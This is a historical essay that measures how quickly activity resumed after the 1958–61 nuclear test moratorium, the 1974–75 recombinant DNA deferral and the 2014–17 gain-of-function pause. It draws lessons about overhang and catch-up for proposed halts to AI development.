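# How fast activity resumed after technology moratoria, and what it suggests for AI halts

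## The three moratoria and how to measure a return

A moratorium, or pause, is a halt to an activity that the people imposing it intend to be temporary. Three moratoria on research or testing that worried the people doing or funding it later ended, and the work was allowed to resume: the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961, the recombinant DNA pause around the 1975 Asilomar conference, and the United States funding pause on gain-of-function research of 2014–2017. What happened after each one ended is relevant to the current debate over how much time a halt to artificial intelligence (AI) development would gain.

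### The halts

The nuclear moratorium was an informal understanding between rival states, never backed by a treaty. President Dwight Eisenhower, in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of talks on a test ban, unless the Soviet Union tested in the meantime. Further years would depend on a working inspection system and progress in arms control. The United States stopped on October 31, 1958, and Britain stopped too, but the Soviet Union tested for a little longer. Eisenhower replied, in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), that this freed the United States from its offer but that it would hold off for the time being. A year later he extended the term by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy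 Commission, as Time reported, and then let it expire. The halt continued until August 30, 1961, when the Soviet Union announced by radio that it was resuming tests, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

The second halt covered some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. The technique was about two years old in July 1974, when eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg wrote to the journal *Science*. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked researchers worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked only for careful thought about a third type,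 joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA. The deferral was voluntary, and scientists everywhere kept to it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Scientists reviewed it at the Asilomar conference in California, which ended on February 27, 1975, according to Fredrickson (1991) in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. The participants agreed that most of the work should go ahead under safeguards. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued formal guidelines in July 1976.

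The third moratorium was a pause in government funding for some gain-of-function research, which covers experiments that may give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. After a run of accidents in federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) announced on October 17, 2014 that it would release no new funding for projects that might make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more dangerous to mammals or more transmissible through the air. According to an FAQ issued the following month (U.S. Government, 2014), agencies had stopped affected contract work already under way but only asked scientists on existing grants to pause voluntarily. Agencies could also make exceptions for urgent public health or national security needs. The pause ended on December 19, 2017.

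Two of the three moratoria lasted about three times as long as first proposed. Eisenhower initially offered a one-year halt in testing, and it lasted two years and ten months. The government meant the gain-of-function pause to take twelve months, and it took three years and two months. The DNA deferral had no fixed term, but Berg and his co-signers had asked for an international meeting early in 1975, and it took place on schedule. The moratoria also differed in who could end them. Any one of the nuclear powers could end the test moratorium alone, the biologists ended their deferral at the 1975 meeting, and the gain-of-function pause lasted until officials finished a new policy.

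### Why planners of AI halts ask about the return

An AI halt is any deliberate stop or delay in developing more capable AI systems, from a wait of weeks between models to a ban on large training runs. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier*. Its first option is a mandatory temporary pause on improving the most capable models, which the group sees as a stopgap until better rules are ready. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes the basic case for restraint, which is that progress on safety takes time. But a halt gives safety work more time only to the extent that developers do not quickly make up the work they missed.

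The worry is usually called overhang, meaning the unused potential that builds up during a halt because a technology's inputs keep improving while the technology stands still. For AI, the main input is computer chips. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, by the research group AI Impacts, found no good example elsewhere but describes the fear for AI. Once a ban ended, developers could immediately train systems with far more computing power than before, and capabilities might leap back to their old trend. Safety researchers would then have less time with each generation of models, and society would have less time to get used to them.

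A pause in AI research could delay later milestones by less than its own length if computing power keeps growing in the meantime. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a single laboratory whose computing power doubles every six months whether or not it is doing research. Extra computing power has diminishing returns, so for a given quality of model the speed of research doubles only every twelve months. At full speed, the laboratory needs 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If it pauses for the first 12 months, it resumes with four times the computing power and moves through every later stage faster. By Gan's formula, it then arrives at about month 23, a little over five months late. The first step after the pause still comes the full twelve months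 late, so the length of the delay depends on which milestone the halt was supposed to delay.

A second model, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), has two rival countries, one six months behind the other. If the leader stops, the follower needs a year to catch up. If both pause while their stocks of chips keep growing, and the follower starts cheating in secret after two years, it would need less than six months. In the summary *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord mentions the related danger that a moratorium could leave many developers just under the forbidden level and ready to race when it lifts.

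Gan's figures are inputs to a scenario, not estimates. Gan also assumes that chips improve at the same rate during a halt. AI Impacts doubts this, because AI developers are among the chipmakers' biggest customers and would presumably buy less. The models show how a quick return could happen, but judging whether past returns were quick requires the historical record and a careful definition of "quick".

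### Measures of a return

Four measures between them describe how an activity comes back.

The restart lag is the time from the end of a halt to the first new activity of the kind that was halted. It depends heavily on the end date, which can be a matter of judgment. The American commitment not to test expired on December 31, 1959, but the three powers in the moratorium tested nothing for another twenty months. It makes more sense to count from the Soviet announcement, because none of the three had said before then that it would test. The DNA pause also has two possible end dates, the close of the Asilomar conference and the release of the NIH guidelines about sixteen months later.

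Size against the last normal year compares activity per year after the halt with activity in the last typical year before it. If there is more, the activity has come back larger than before. Size against the old trend is a harder test that compares activity with the level it would have reached without the halt. Activity that reaches this level is back on trend. The last measure is the length of any surge, because one busy year adds much less to the total than ten.

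A hypothetical example shows how far these can differ. Suppose an activity runs at 100 units a year and grows by 20% a year, then stops completely for three years. Without the halt, output in those years would have been 120, 144 and 173 units, so the halt prevented about 437 units of work. Output in the first year back would otherwise have been 100 × 1.2⁴, or about 207 units.

| Units in the first year back | Against the last normal year | Against the old trend | Lost work recovered that year |
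|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | the same | 52% below | none |
| 150 | 50% larger | 28% below | none |
| 207 | about double | on trend | none |
| 300 | triple | 45% above | 93 of 437 units |

A return at 150 amounts to growth of under 11% a year over the four years since the last normal one, about half the old pace, though it would probably look like a boom because activity is 50% higher than ever before. If activity then grows at its old 20% a year, it stays 28% below trend permanently. Catch-up growth is growth after a halt that is faster than growth before it and closes some or all of the gap to the old trend, so this return is larger than before but includes no catch-up growth. Growth of 40% a year would close the gap in about two years, but the shortfall in the meantime would add about 100 units to the loss. Even the return at 300 recovers only a fifth of the missing work in its first year,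 and if the surge then ended, the rest would stay lost.

The same figures can be expressed as delays. If activity returns at 120, it resumes exactly where it left off, so its yearly rate is three years behind the old trend, the full length of the halt. At 150 it is about 1.8 years behind. At 207 the yearly rate is not behind at all, though the 437 units are still missing. For anyone planning a halt to gain time, the comparison with the old trend therefore matters more than the comparison with the last normal year.

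### Traps in the record

People who know that a halt is coming may hurry to finish their work first, which inflates the baseline. In his April 1958 *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, Eisenhower complained that the Soviet Union had declared a halt of its own just after a test series of "unprecedented intensity". The Soviets tested intensively again in the weeks before the Geneva talks. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 116 explosions worldwide in 1958, against 55 in 1957. A comparison with 1958 can make a strong return look weak, and a trend line drawn through that peak would make it look weaker still, so 1957 is the safer baseline.

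What people count may also change. The American total of nuclear tests is 1,030 or 1,054, depending on whether it includes 24 joint tests with Britain, but that small difference is easy to correct. The change in definition is more serious for gain-of-function research. The 2014 pause applied to three named groups of viruses. Its replacement, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), applies to work expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning an enhanced version of any pathogen likely to spread widely among people and make them seriously ill. Project counts under the two definitions are therefore not comparable. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* says that public discussion has often treated these terms as interchangeable, so press reports are a poor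 guide to the numbers.

Activity can also grow after a halt for reasons unrelated to it, and recombinant DNA is the clearest case of this risk. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the organizers, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), already expected the research to "develop very quickly" and to spread to many biological problems. One would expect use of a powerful new method to grow rapidly with or without a pause. The first cloning experiments date only from 1973, so there is almost no earlier trend against which to judge whether the field caught up.

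### Four questions for each case

The measures describe a return without explaining it. Four questions help with the explanation, and they are the same for every case.

Retained capacity is the staff, sites and equipment that stay in working order during a halt, and it should shorten the restart lag. When the American commitment lapsed, Eisenhower promised in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that weapons research, development and laboratory experiments would continue without the tests. The NIH director, Francis Collins, said that his agency kept assessing and funding some experiments during the gain-of-function pause, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

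Designs, plans and proposals can pile up during a halt and produce a burst of activity when it ends, which fades once people have used up the backlog. American intelligence analysts, in *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), thought the Soviet Union might want to test weapons it had stockpiled without testing. The AI Futures Project thinks companies might similarly use the pause in its own proposal to generate training data for later.

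We ask whether each halt faced pressure from a rival, because fear that someone else will start first can end a halt early and increase the activity that follows. Burr and Montford (2003), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the nuclear test moratorium, attribute its end to pressure for testing on both sides of the Cold War.

Successor rules, the restrictions that replace a halt when it is lifted, can keep activity low long after the halt ends. AI Impacts argues that bans are seldom fully reversed and cites the DNA pause as an example, although it describes the 1974 deferral as a ban on all recombinant DNA experiments. The deferral requested in the letter was much narrower. If strict rules follow a halt, a small return may be due to those rules and reveal little about how fast the work could have resumed without them.

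## The 1958–1961 nuclear test moratorium and the Soviet return

### Terms without a treaty

The nuclear test moratorium rested on public statements by three governments. Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year without a treaty, but he would renew the offer year by year only under an agreement that negotiators at Geneva had yet to write. The negotiators never finished it, so the yearly renewals never began.

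After the American commitment lapsed at the end of 1959, the moratorium depended on two looser promises. The United States said it would give public notice before testing again, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website. On January 3, 1960, Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev pledged that his country would not test unless the Western nations did.

France had no bomb when the moratorium began and never joined it. It exploded its first on February 13, 1960, and the Arms Control Association counts three French tests that year and two in 1961. (The Nuclear Weapon Archive wrongly lists France among the countries that made no move to test.) On a strict reading of his pledge, Khrushchev could have treated it as void six weeks after he made it. The Soviet Union kept to the moratorium for eighteen months after the first French test, so the French tests do little to explain when it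 resumed testing.

The moratorium also had no inspectors. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides concluded in Geneva that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The posts depended on a test ban treaty, so during the moratorium each side had only its own instruments. The United States collected radioactive debris with aircraft and balloons, and photographed Soviet atomic sites from U-2 spy planes until the Soviet Union shot one down on May 1, 1960.

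### From Geneva to Berlin

Inspection was the main obstacle in the talks. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the site of any tremor that might have been a test, partly because Eisenhower saw inspection as a way to open up Soviet society. The Soviet Union wanted a veto over such visits and control posts staffed mainly by the host country. It later dropped its demand for a veto, but by then the Americans had new data suggesting that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. The data turned out to be wrong, but they set the talks back in late 1959.

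The two sides came closest in the spring of 1960, when they agreed in outline to ban every test except small underground ones and to place a moratorium on those. They still had to agree on the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium, which the leaders could have settled at a summit in Paris that May. The U-2 affair ended that chance, as Burr and Montford relate. The new Kennedy administration tried again, and on April 18, 1961 the United States and Britain put forward a complete draft treaty. The Soviet delegate had returned to the talks without constructive proposals, according to the Australian prime minister, Robert Menzies, in *Statement by the Prime Minister*.

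In their estimate of September 7, 1961, reproduced in the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), American intelligence analysts offered an explanation for this loss of interest. They thought Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume testing soon and take the blame, leaving the Soviet Union free to follow. By July or August it appeared that the Americans would not go first, and the Soviet leaders had to decide for themselves whether to resume testing.

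Meanwhile a crisis was building over West Berlin, a Western-held enclave inside East Germany whose status Khrushchev wanted to change. On June 21 he told a rally in Moscow that Soviet tests would resume as soon as American ones did. On July 10 he summoned weapons scientists to the Kremlin and told them he planned to resume testing that fall, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *An unearthly spectacle* (2021). The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected that more tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. The American analysts, who didn't know about this meeting, guessed that the decision came in late July.

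The Soviet Union announced by radio at 7 p.m. Washington time on August 30, 1961 (August 31 in Moscow), that it would resume testing. American officials had learned of the announcement in advance through intelligence, and the White House published its reply about two hours after the broadcast, according to the U.S. State Department. The Soviet Union conducted its first test, a 16-kiloton explosion at the Semipalatinsk site in Kazakhstan, on September 1. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks later.

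The restart lag was therefore a day or two from the announcement. That is a poor measure of how quickly a country can resume testing, because the Soviet government announced its return only when it was ready. The first explosion came 53 days after the Kremlin meeting, and even that is too short a measure if preparations began before the meeting.

### The size of the return

The table below gives the yearly number of American and Soviet tests, from the Arms Control Association, and the combined yield of the Soviet tests, from *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC). NRDC, an American environmental group, worked from an official list the Russian government published in 1996. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a megaton equals a million tons of TNT.

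| Year | American tests | Soviet tests | Soviet yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 18 | 9 | 2.0 |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 6.2 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 16.2 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 86.4 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 133.8 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 1965 | 38 | 14 | 0.3 |

The Soviet test counts are more certain than the yields. The Russian list gives only a range for some explosions, such as 150 to 1,500 kilotons, so total yields can differ by a few percent between tabulations.

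The 59 tests of 1961 all took place between September 1 and November 4, a span of 65 days. Older American accounts give 45 shots for the same period, and early in 1962 Time's *The Atom* reported "some 50 tests". American instruments most likely missed the smallest explosions. Fourteen of the 59 tests had yields below one kiloton, and without them the total is exactly 45. The match may be partly luck, since the list gives the yields of two other tests only as between one ton and 20 kilotons. The later total of 59 is more reliable because it comes from the government that carried out the tests.

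By any simple comparison, Soviet testing resumed at a higher level than before the moratorium. The Soviet Union carried out 3.7 times as many tests in the last four months of 1961 as in all of 1957, the last normal year, and almost five times as many in 1962. Combined yield rose even more, to about 14 times the 1957 figure in 1961 and 21 times in 1962. The five largest Soviet tests, all from these two years, accounted for 127 of the two years' 220 megatons.

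The Soviet trend before the moratorium is harder to establish because the program was young and had carried out few tests, with 6 in 1955, 9 in 1956 and 16 in 1957. Continued growth of about five tests a year would have produced 36 tests in 1961 and 41 in 1962, well below the actual counts, while continued growth of about 63% a year would have produced 114 and 186, well above them. No program could sustain 63% growth for long, so the return was probably above trend, but three data points cannot prove it.

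### Making up the lost tests

The Soviet rush to test in 1958, which makes that year a poor baseline, came in two bursts. According to NRDC, the Soviet Union carried out 13 tests between January 4 and March 22, eleven of them in the last four weeks, and then declared its own halt. It resumed on September 30 and carried out 21 more tests in five weeks. The last two were 10-kiloton explosions at the Kapustin Yar missile range on November 1 and 3, after the talks had opened.

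Some of the tests in those rushes would otherwise have happened in 1959, so averaging the rush, the halt and the return together is fairer.

| | 1957 | 1958 | Yearly average, 1958–1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American tests | 32 | 77 | 36.6 |
| Soviet tests | 16 | 34 | 34.4 |
| Soviet yield (megatons) | 6.2 | 16.2 | 47.3 |

The Soviet Union carried out 172 tests in the five years, despite nearly three years without any. Its yearly average was slightly higher than its total for 1958, its busiest year before the moratorium. It would have carried out 80 tests at the 1957 rate, or 155 if the yearly number had grown by five each year, so it made up the lost tests on either assumption. It fell short only if testing would otherwise have kept growing at the old percentage rate, which would have meant about 440 tests. The United States averaged a little more than its 1957 rate, so it also made up its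 missing tests, though by a much smaller margin.

Later tests made up for the number missed, but not for the lost time. The Soviet Union and the United States kept adding weapons to their stockpiles during the moratorium, but the lack of tests held back new warhead designs, as Wellerstein notes. Weapons designers got results in late 1961 or 1962 that they might have had in 1959.

The Soviet surge was also short, lasting sixteen months from September 1961 to December 25, 1962, with a long break in between. After November 4, 1961, the Soviet Union carried out only one test, underground in February, before resuming on August 1. It then tested 78 times in less than five months and halted again until March 1964. By then a 1963 treaty had banned all but underground tests, and the Nuclear Weapon Archive attributes this second gap partly to preparations for large-scale underground testing. From 1964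 to 1969 the Soviet Union averaged just under 16 tests a year, almost exactly as many as in 1957.

### Preparation during the halt

Retained capacity explains much of the speed. American analysts wrote in September 1961 that "contingent test site preparations" had been under way for many months before the decision. French officials also called the first test long premeditated and said that a test of its type needed several weeks of preparation, according to a September 4, 1961 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

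The Soviet Union was testing at three sites within ten days of resuming in September 1961. It began with a bomb exploded in the air at Semipalatinsk, which had not hosted a nuclear explosion since March 22, 1958. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) dates the site's quiet period from November 1958, but all 21 tests in the rush of autumn 1958 took place at Kapustin Yar or on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Testing resumed at Kapustin Yar on September 6 and at Novaya Zemlya, with a 2.7-megaton explosion, on September 10. Both sites hosted tests on October 27. On October 11 the Soviet Union carried out its first underground test, in a tunnel at Semipalatinsk that workers must have prepared beforehand.

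There is less direct evidence about stored designs, but it supports the same conclusion. On August 30, the Soviet Union announced that it had "worked out designs" for bombs of 20, 30, 50 and 100 megatons. NRDC lists 47 of the 59 tests in the 1961 series as weapon development or modification, and the rest as studies of weapon effects, physics or safety. A program that started designing in July could hardly have had 47 such devices ready by early November.

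### The 50-megaton bomb

The largest weapon ever exploded combined old and new work. In late 1955 the Soviet minister Avraamiy Zavenyagin proposed enlarging an existing hydrogen bomb to a yield of tens of megatons. Engineers had the device ready in the fall of 1956. Its front casing alone was welded from 1,520 pieces. Officials postponed the test because scientists could not reliably predict the weather, and so could not predict how the blast and fallout would spread. After Zavenyagin died, the government shelved the project. In 1958 it ordered the parts dismantled, and only the casing stayed in storage.

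In February 1958, eight months before the moratorium began, the Soviet Union successfully tested a new type of hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb has two stages, a small fission bomb and a larger part that it compresses and ignites. The physicists Yuri Trutnev and Yuri Babaev had found a more efficient way to carry energy from the first to the second, which allowed a much bigger yield for the same weight. In May 1960, during the moratorium, some of their colleagues read speculation in the foreign press about bombs in the gigaton range (thousands of megatons). They immediately tried to work out whether such weapons were plausible, and sketched the scheme they later used. Wellerstein draws this account from participants' memoirs and later recollections.

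At the July 10 meeting, someone proposed a 100-megaton bomb and Khrushchev seized on the idea. The scientists found the old casing and apparently decided to build a full-scale device because of its size. In less than four months, Sakharov's team designed the bomb, made the parts, and planned a safe test. The bomb would weigh 24 to 26 tons, as much as the 1956 bomb, but be more than twice as powerful. Near the end, a colleague warned that it might not work, and Sakharov changed the design only days before the test. He had already replaced the uranium in the final stage with lead, which cut the yield from 100 megatons to 50 and sharply reduced the fallout. On October 30, 1961, a bomber dropped it over Novaya Zemlya.

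Scientists from the two Soviet weapons laboratories later disagreed about how much of the bomb's design was new. Leonid Feoktistov, from the rival laboratory, thought the bomb was just an increase in weight and size. Trutnev and two other designers answered that the design was far from simple and might well have given less than the intended yield. Both accounts fit a quick return that depended on earlier work, since the casing and the basic principle were several years old and the remaining task was difficult but short. The Soviet Union never deployed the bomb.

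Even without it, the 1961 tests would have yielded 36 megatons, more than twice the yield of the 1958 tests.

### The question of secret tests

If the Soviet Union had tested in secret during the moratorium, its return to testing would have been less of a restart than it appeared. American critics of the moratorium had developed elaborate theories of how a country might cheat. One was decoupling, or exploding a bomb inside a large underground cavity to muffle the shock, which might make a 10-kiloton explosion look like one kiloton to distant instruments. American analysts assessed the possibility of secret tests in April 1961 and had not ruled it out by September. In their September 7 estimate, they wrote only that if the Soviets had tested secretly, some of the new tests would be designed to exploit the results.

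The Russian list contains no tests between November 3, 1958 and September 1, 1961, and it records the October 1961 tunnel explosion as the first Soviet underground test. If the list is accurate, the Soviet Union had not previously carried out an underground test, the kind that most worried American critics. The list omits about 100 hydronuclear tests, experiments with nuclear material designed to release less energy than a ton of TNT. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives no dates for these, so some could have taken place during the moratorium. But their yields stayed below 100 kilograms of TNT, far too small to show whether a complete bomb would work.

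### Stored work or a show of force

Historians and officials have explained the Soviet return to testing as both a technical necessity and a political gesture. They argue that scientists and soldiers had a backlog of weapons they wanted to test and could do so once the moratorium ended, and that Khrushchev used the explosions to frighten Western governments during the Berlin crisis.

Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that scientists and the military had pressed him to resume testing. The American analysts agreed that technical motives had been growing for some time. They thought work on missile defense was probably the most urgent, followed by bombs with very high or very low yields and ways to save nuclear material. NRDC later judged that two small explosions in space on October 27, 1961 were probably part of missile defense work. Time reported in early 1962 that a panel under the physicist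 Hans Bethe had found the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States, so the tests evidently had some technical value.

The political account better explains the timing. In an estimate in the State Department's collection, analysts described Soviet attempts that summer to put pressure on the West with an air show, a halt to troop cuts and a bigger defense budget. When these failed, Soviet leaders turned to nuclear tests. They announced the decision two days before a conference of neutral countries in Belgrade, and the analysts thought they hoped to cause alarm there and prompt calls for negotiation. Time reported protests from Danish workers, Nigerian trade unionists and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, among others. Khrushchev announced the 50-megaton test in a speech almost two weeks ahead, and a film crew recorded the preparations to impress party officials and foreign visitors.

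The yields of the Soviet tests suggest that the backlog explains their number. Of the 59 tests in 1961, 38 had a yield of 20 kilotons or less. NRDC takes the large share of such small tests across the whole Soviet program as a sign that many were trials of primaries. The fourteen explosions below one kiloton would not have frightened anyone in Berlin or Washington, especially if American instruments missed them. A leader who wanted only to make an impression could have done so with a few very large bombs. Most likely, the crisis determined the date and encouraged the most spectacular tests, while most of the tests came from the backlog.

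Both explanations fit 1962 less well. The Berlin crisis had eased after the wall was built, and the designers had already tested many of the devices waiting since 1958. Yet the Soviet Union carried out 79 tests, more than in the year before. One reason may be that the United States had begun a large series of atmospheric tests that April. Another may be that the Soviet Union was again testing ahead of a halt, as it had in 1958. It carried out 14 of the 79 tests in the last eight days before the halt began on December 26. Sakharov had hoped the 1961 series would teach the Soviet Union enough that it would never need another in the atmosphere, but a larger one followed nine months later.

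## The United States' return to nuclear testing, 1961–1963

When the Soviet Union announced on August 30, 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, the United States had a busy test site in Nevada but no usable one in the Pacific. It conducted an underground test in Nevada on September 15, sixteen days after the announcement and two weeks after the first Soviet test. Its first atmospheric test since the moratorium came on April 25, 1962, almost eight months after the announcement. Because the same government resumed the two kinds of testing at very different speeds after the same moratorium, the case is useful for judging how much retained capacity matters.

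The fullest history is Ogle (1985), *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*. William Ogle led the test division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and was the senior scientist on the Pacific task force in 1962. He interviewed more than 70 people for the book, which the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted as background for anyone who might have to restart atmospheric testing. He died in 1984, and four colleagues finished the text and added an epilogue arguing that the country should not give up testing. All five had made their careers in testing, so their account of dates, crews and equipment is safer to rely on than their policy conclusions.

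### What each site kept

The moratorium stopped nuclear explosions, but four programs that needed the same people kept the Nevada Test Site occupied. Rover was developing a nuclear reactor to power rockets, and Pluto was developing one for an air-breathing engine. Plowshare planned to use nuclear explosions for peaceful jobs such as digging harbors. Vela was looking for ways to detect other countries' tests, and its seismic branch, Vela Uniform, planned underground explosions in Nevada.

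Each of these programs preserved some part of the testing system. The Los Alamos engineers who had built test equipment moved to Rover. The chemists who measured a bomb's yield from its debris practiced on Rover's reactor exhaust, as did an Air Force squadron whose aircraft sampled radioactive clouds. At Livermore, the other weapons laboratory, Plowshare needed almost the same measurements as a weapons test. Miners kept digging tunnels, and the contractors who ran the site kept their radiation safety, weather and firing crews. Ogle writes that by the end of August 1961, Nevada had eight or ten places ready for a full-scale explosion.

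The tunnels suited Livermore better than Los Alamos, which wanted to test in deep holes drilled straight down. Los Alamos asked for four such holes in 1959, first at 1,100 feet and then at 1,200, but officials in Washington never approved the money. In August 1961 the site had about 20,000 feet of tunnel and only four suitable drilled holes, each 500 feet deep. Ogle thought the AEC had spent its construction money in the wrong place.

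The laboratories also lost skills that no substitute program used. For a time, Los Alamos was in serious danger of losing its ability to record how a bomb's chain reaction grows. A group that made detailed measurements inside hydrogen bombs had little to do, and its morale was very poor by 1961.

The Pacific had no substitute work on this scale. At the end of 1958 the Army had about 1,000 people at Eniwetok, the atoll in the Marshall Islands that was the main Pacific test base. In August 1959 the military put the base on standby, promising that it could resume testing within twelve months. By December about 20 people remained from the joint military and scientific task force that had run the Pacific tests. In mid-1960 the AEC handed the atoll to a missile range. The task force shrank to a planning staff, and the government abolished it on June 30, 1961, two months before the Soviet announcement.

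Officials closed the Pacific base mainly because they did not expect to use it again. The Marshall Islanders had asked the United Nations to stop the tests there, and the State Department thought more of them would be politically unwise. Planners also assumed that any agreement would at least ban atmospheric tests. Ogle found no sign that anyone involved in the decision, up to the president, believed fallout from further tests would be a serious hazard, but officials expected public fear of fallout to force a ban.

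Ogle thought the biggest loss was a staff of about 60 military planners, which broke up in the summer of 1959. Between test series, the planners had asked every group of experimenters what it needed and turned the answers into orders for ships, aircraft and buildings. In 1958, though, Ogle had argued that a central planning organization was of secondary importance and would bore the people in it.

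### Preparing in secret

By the spring of 1961 the laboratories wanted to be able to test within days of an order, but test ban talks were under way in Geneva. General Betts, who directed weapons work at AEC headquarters, warned that news of preparations might suggest that the United States was not negotiating in good faith. He allowed quiet planning but held back any work that reporters might notice.

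In practice this again favored tunnels. In June the Nevada site manager had contractors start work on Livermore's tunnels and bill it to Vela Uniform, whose digging could be explained publicly. Drilling rigs were much harder to hide, and Betts told colleagues he saw no quiet way to drill the holes Los Alamos needed.

The secrecy soon failed, after reporters toured the site on July 8 and published stories about two tunnel complexes intended for nuclear tests. Livermore's director, John Foster, argued that the government had nothing left to hide and should get on with the work. That month the physicist Norman Ramsey made a similar argument to a scientific advisory committee to the AEC. He thought visible drilling would merely show the Soviet Union that the Americans were serious, but Betts still refused.

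As a result, at the end of August the AEC had authorized no new deep holes and had not ordered the special cable it needed to carry measurements from a device to recording equipment. Each test used a large amount of this cable. In a paper of August 17, Betts estimated that the site could support perhaps four useful tests before shortages began to interfere. Suppliers promised cable in one to three months, and he expected them to be one to four months late.

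### Sixteen days in Nevada

Betts lifted the restrictions on August 31 and asked for a first explosion by September 14, adding that meeting the date mattered more than the scientific results. The next day, before news of the first Soviet explosion, Los Alamos director Norris Bradbury replied that his senior staff thought the plan insane. They feared that the Soviet Union would trick the United States into testing first.

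President John Kennedy waited a few days. On September 3 he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests without new inspections. After two more Soviet explosions, Kennedy announced on September 5 that the United States would resume testing underground. AEC officials had considered testing a very small device almost immediately, but this would have used up scarce cable. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, warned that an immediate American test would also support Soviet claims that the United States had been preparing all along.

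Politics then determined the order of the tests. Los Alamos could have fired on September 10 or 11, but Kennedy wanted Livermore's test first because its explosion would be large enough for foreign observers to detect, and he did not want two tests on the same day. Livermore fired its device, Antler, in a tunnel on September 15, and Los Alamos fired Shrew the next day at the bottom of a drilled hole.

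Within minutes of the Antler explosion, radioactive gas was pouring out of the tunnel entrance. It also escaped through the ground above. Livermore lost almost all its data and had to abandon the whole tunnel system for a time. Shrew, about 325 feet down, leaked only a little gas, and its instruments worked. Choosing tunnels during the moratorium had therefore helped the program restart quickly but left it with a method that did not reliably contain an explosion.

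Testing in Nevada restarted quickly, but the designers learned very little from the first explosion. Los Alamos then planned about two tests a month. Kennedy wanted faster testing, and on September 20 Betts told the laboratories that they could no longer plan for a pace they could sustain indefinitely. Betts thought the president was impatient at the Soviet rate of testing and might also fear that public pressure would soon force another halt. The United States carried out ten underground tests by the end of the year. At that rate it would have completed 34 in a full year, slightly more than its 32 tests of all kinds in 1957.

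The ten tests were also more than the United States had carried out underground in any year except 1958. The first explosion designed to stay contained underground took place only in September 1957, so the quick restart in Nevada partly reflected the growth of a new method. Even experienced staff underestimated the method. In September 1961 Bradbury doubted that anyone could test devices much above 100 kilotons underground or measure the yields of hydrogen bombs there, and he was wrong on both points.

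### Eight months to the Pacific

To resume atmospheric testing, the AEC needed a test site, a new task force and a presidential decision, and in September 1961 it had none of these. Early that month its officials estimated that large tests overseas would take at least three months to prepare. An earlier standby plan for Eniwetok had assumed twelve months. The actual lag was almost eight months, although the United States had by then given up Eniwetok as a test base and started again elsewhere.

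The new site was Christmas Island, a British-controlled atoll in the central Pacific. Time reported that Britain agreed to lend it only in early 1962, and attributed Kennedy's decision to months of debate. Kennedy preferred not to announce the decision until the sites were ready, because the announcement would set off protests.

The dismantled base alone does not easily explain the delay. In September 1961 officials thought they could conduct small atmospheric tests in Nevada within a few weeks, and one AEC manager thought local opinion would accept them. The United States did not test in the atmosphere there until July 1962, ten months later. Nevada had the crews, so the president's reluctance is the more likely explanation. Ogle believed the task force would have used Eniwetok if it had stayed open, but he was not sure the tests would have started sooner.

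The United States probably resumed underground testing so quickly mainly because it had kept the capacity to do so, since it could not have built a tunnel in sixteen days, however strong the political will. In the Pacific, the lack of a base delayed testing by at least a few months, and political hesitation may have added several more.

### The size of the return

The United States resumed testing on a much larger scale than before the moratorium. The table gives yearly counts by type of test, from the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2000). The department classifies shots that blast a crater in the ground as underground tests.

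| Year | All tests | Underground | In the air, on the surface or underwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 5 | 27 |
| 1958 | 77 | 15 | 62 |
| 1961 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1962 | 96 | 57 | 39 |
| 1963 | 47 | 43 | 4 |
| 1964 | 45 | 45 | 0 |

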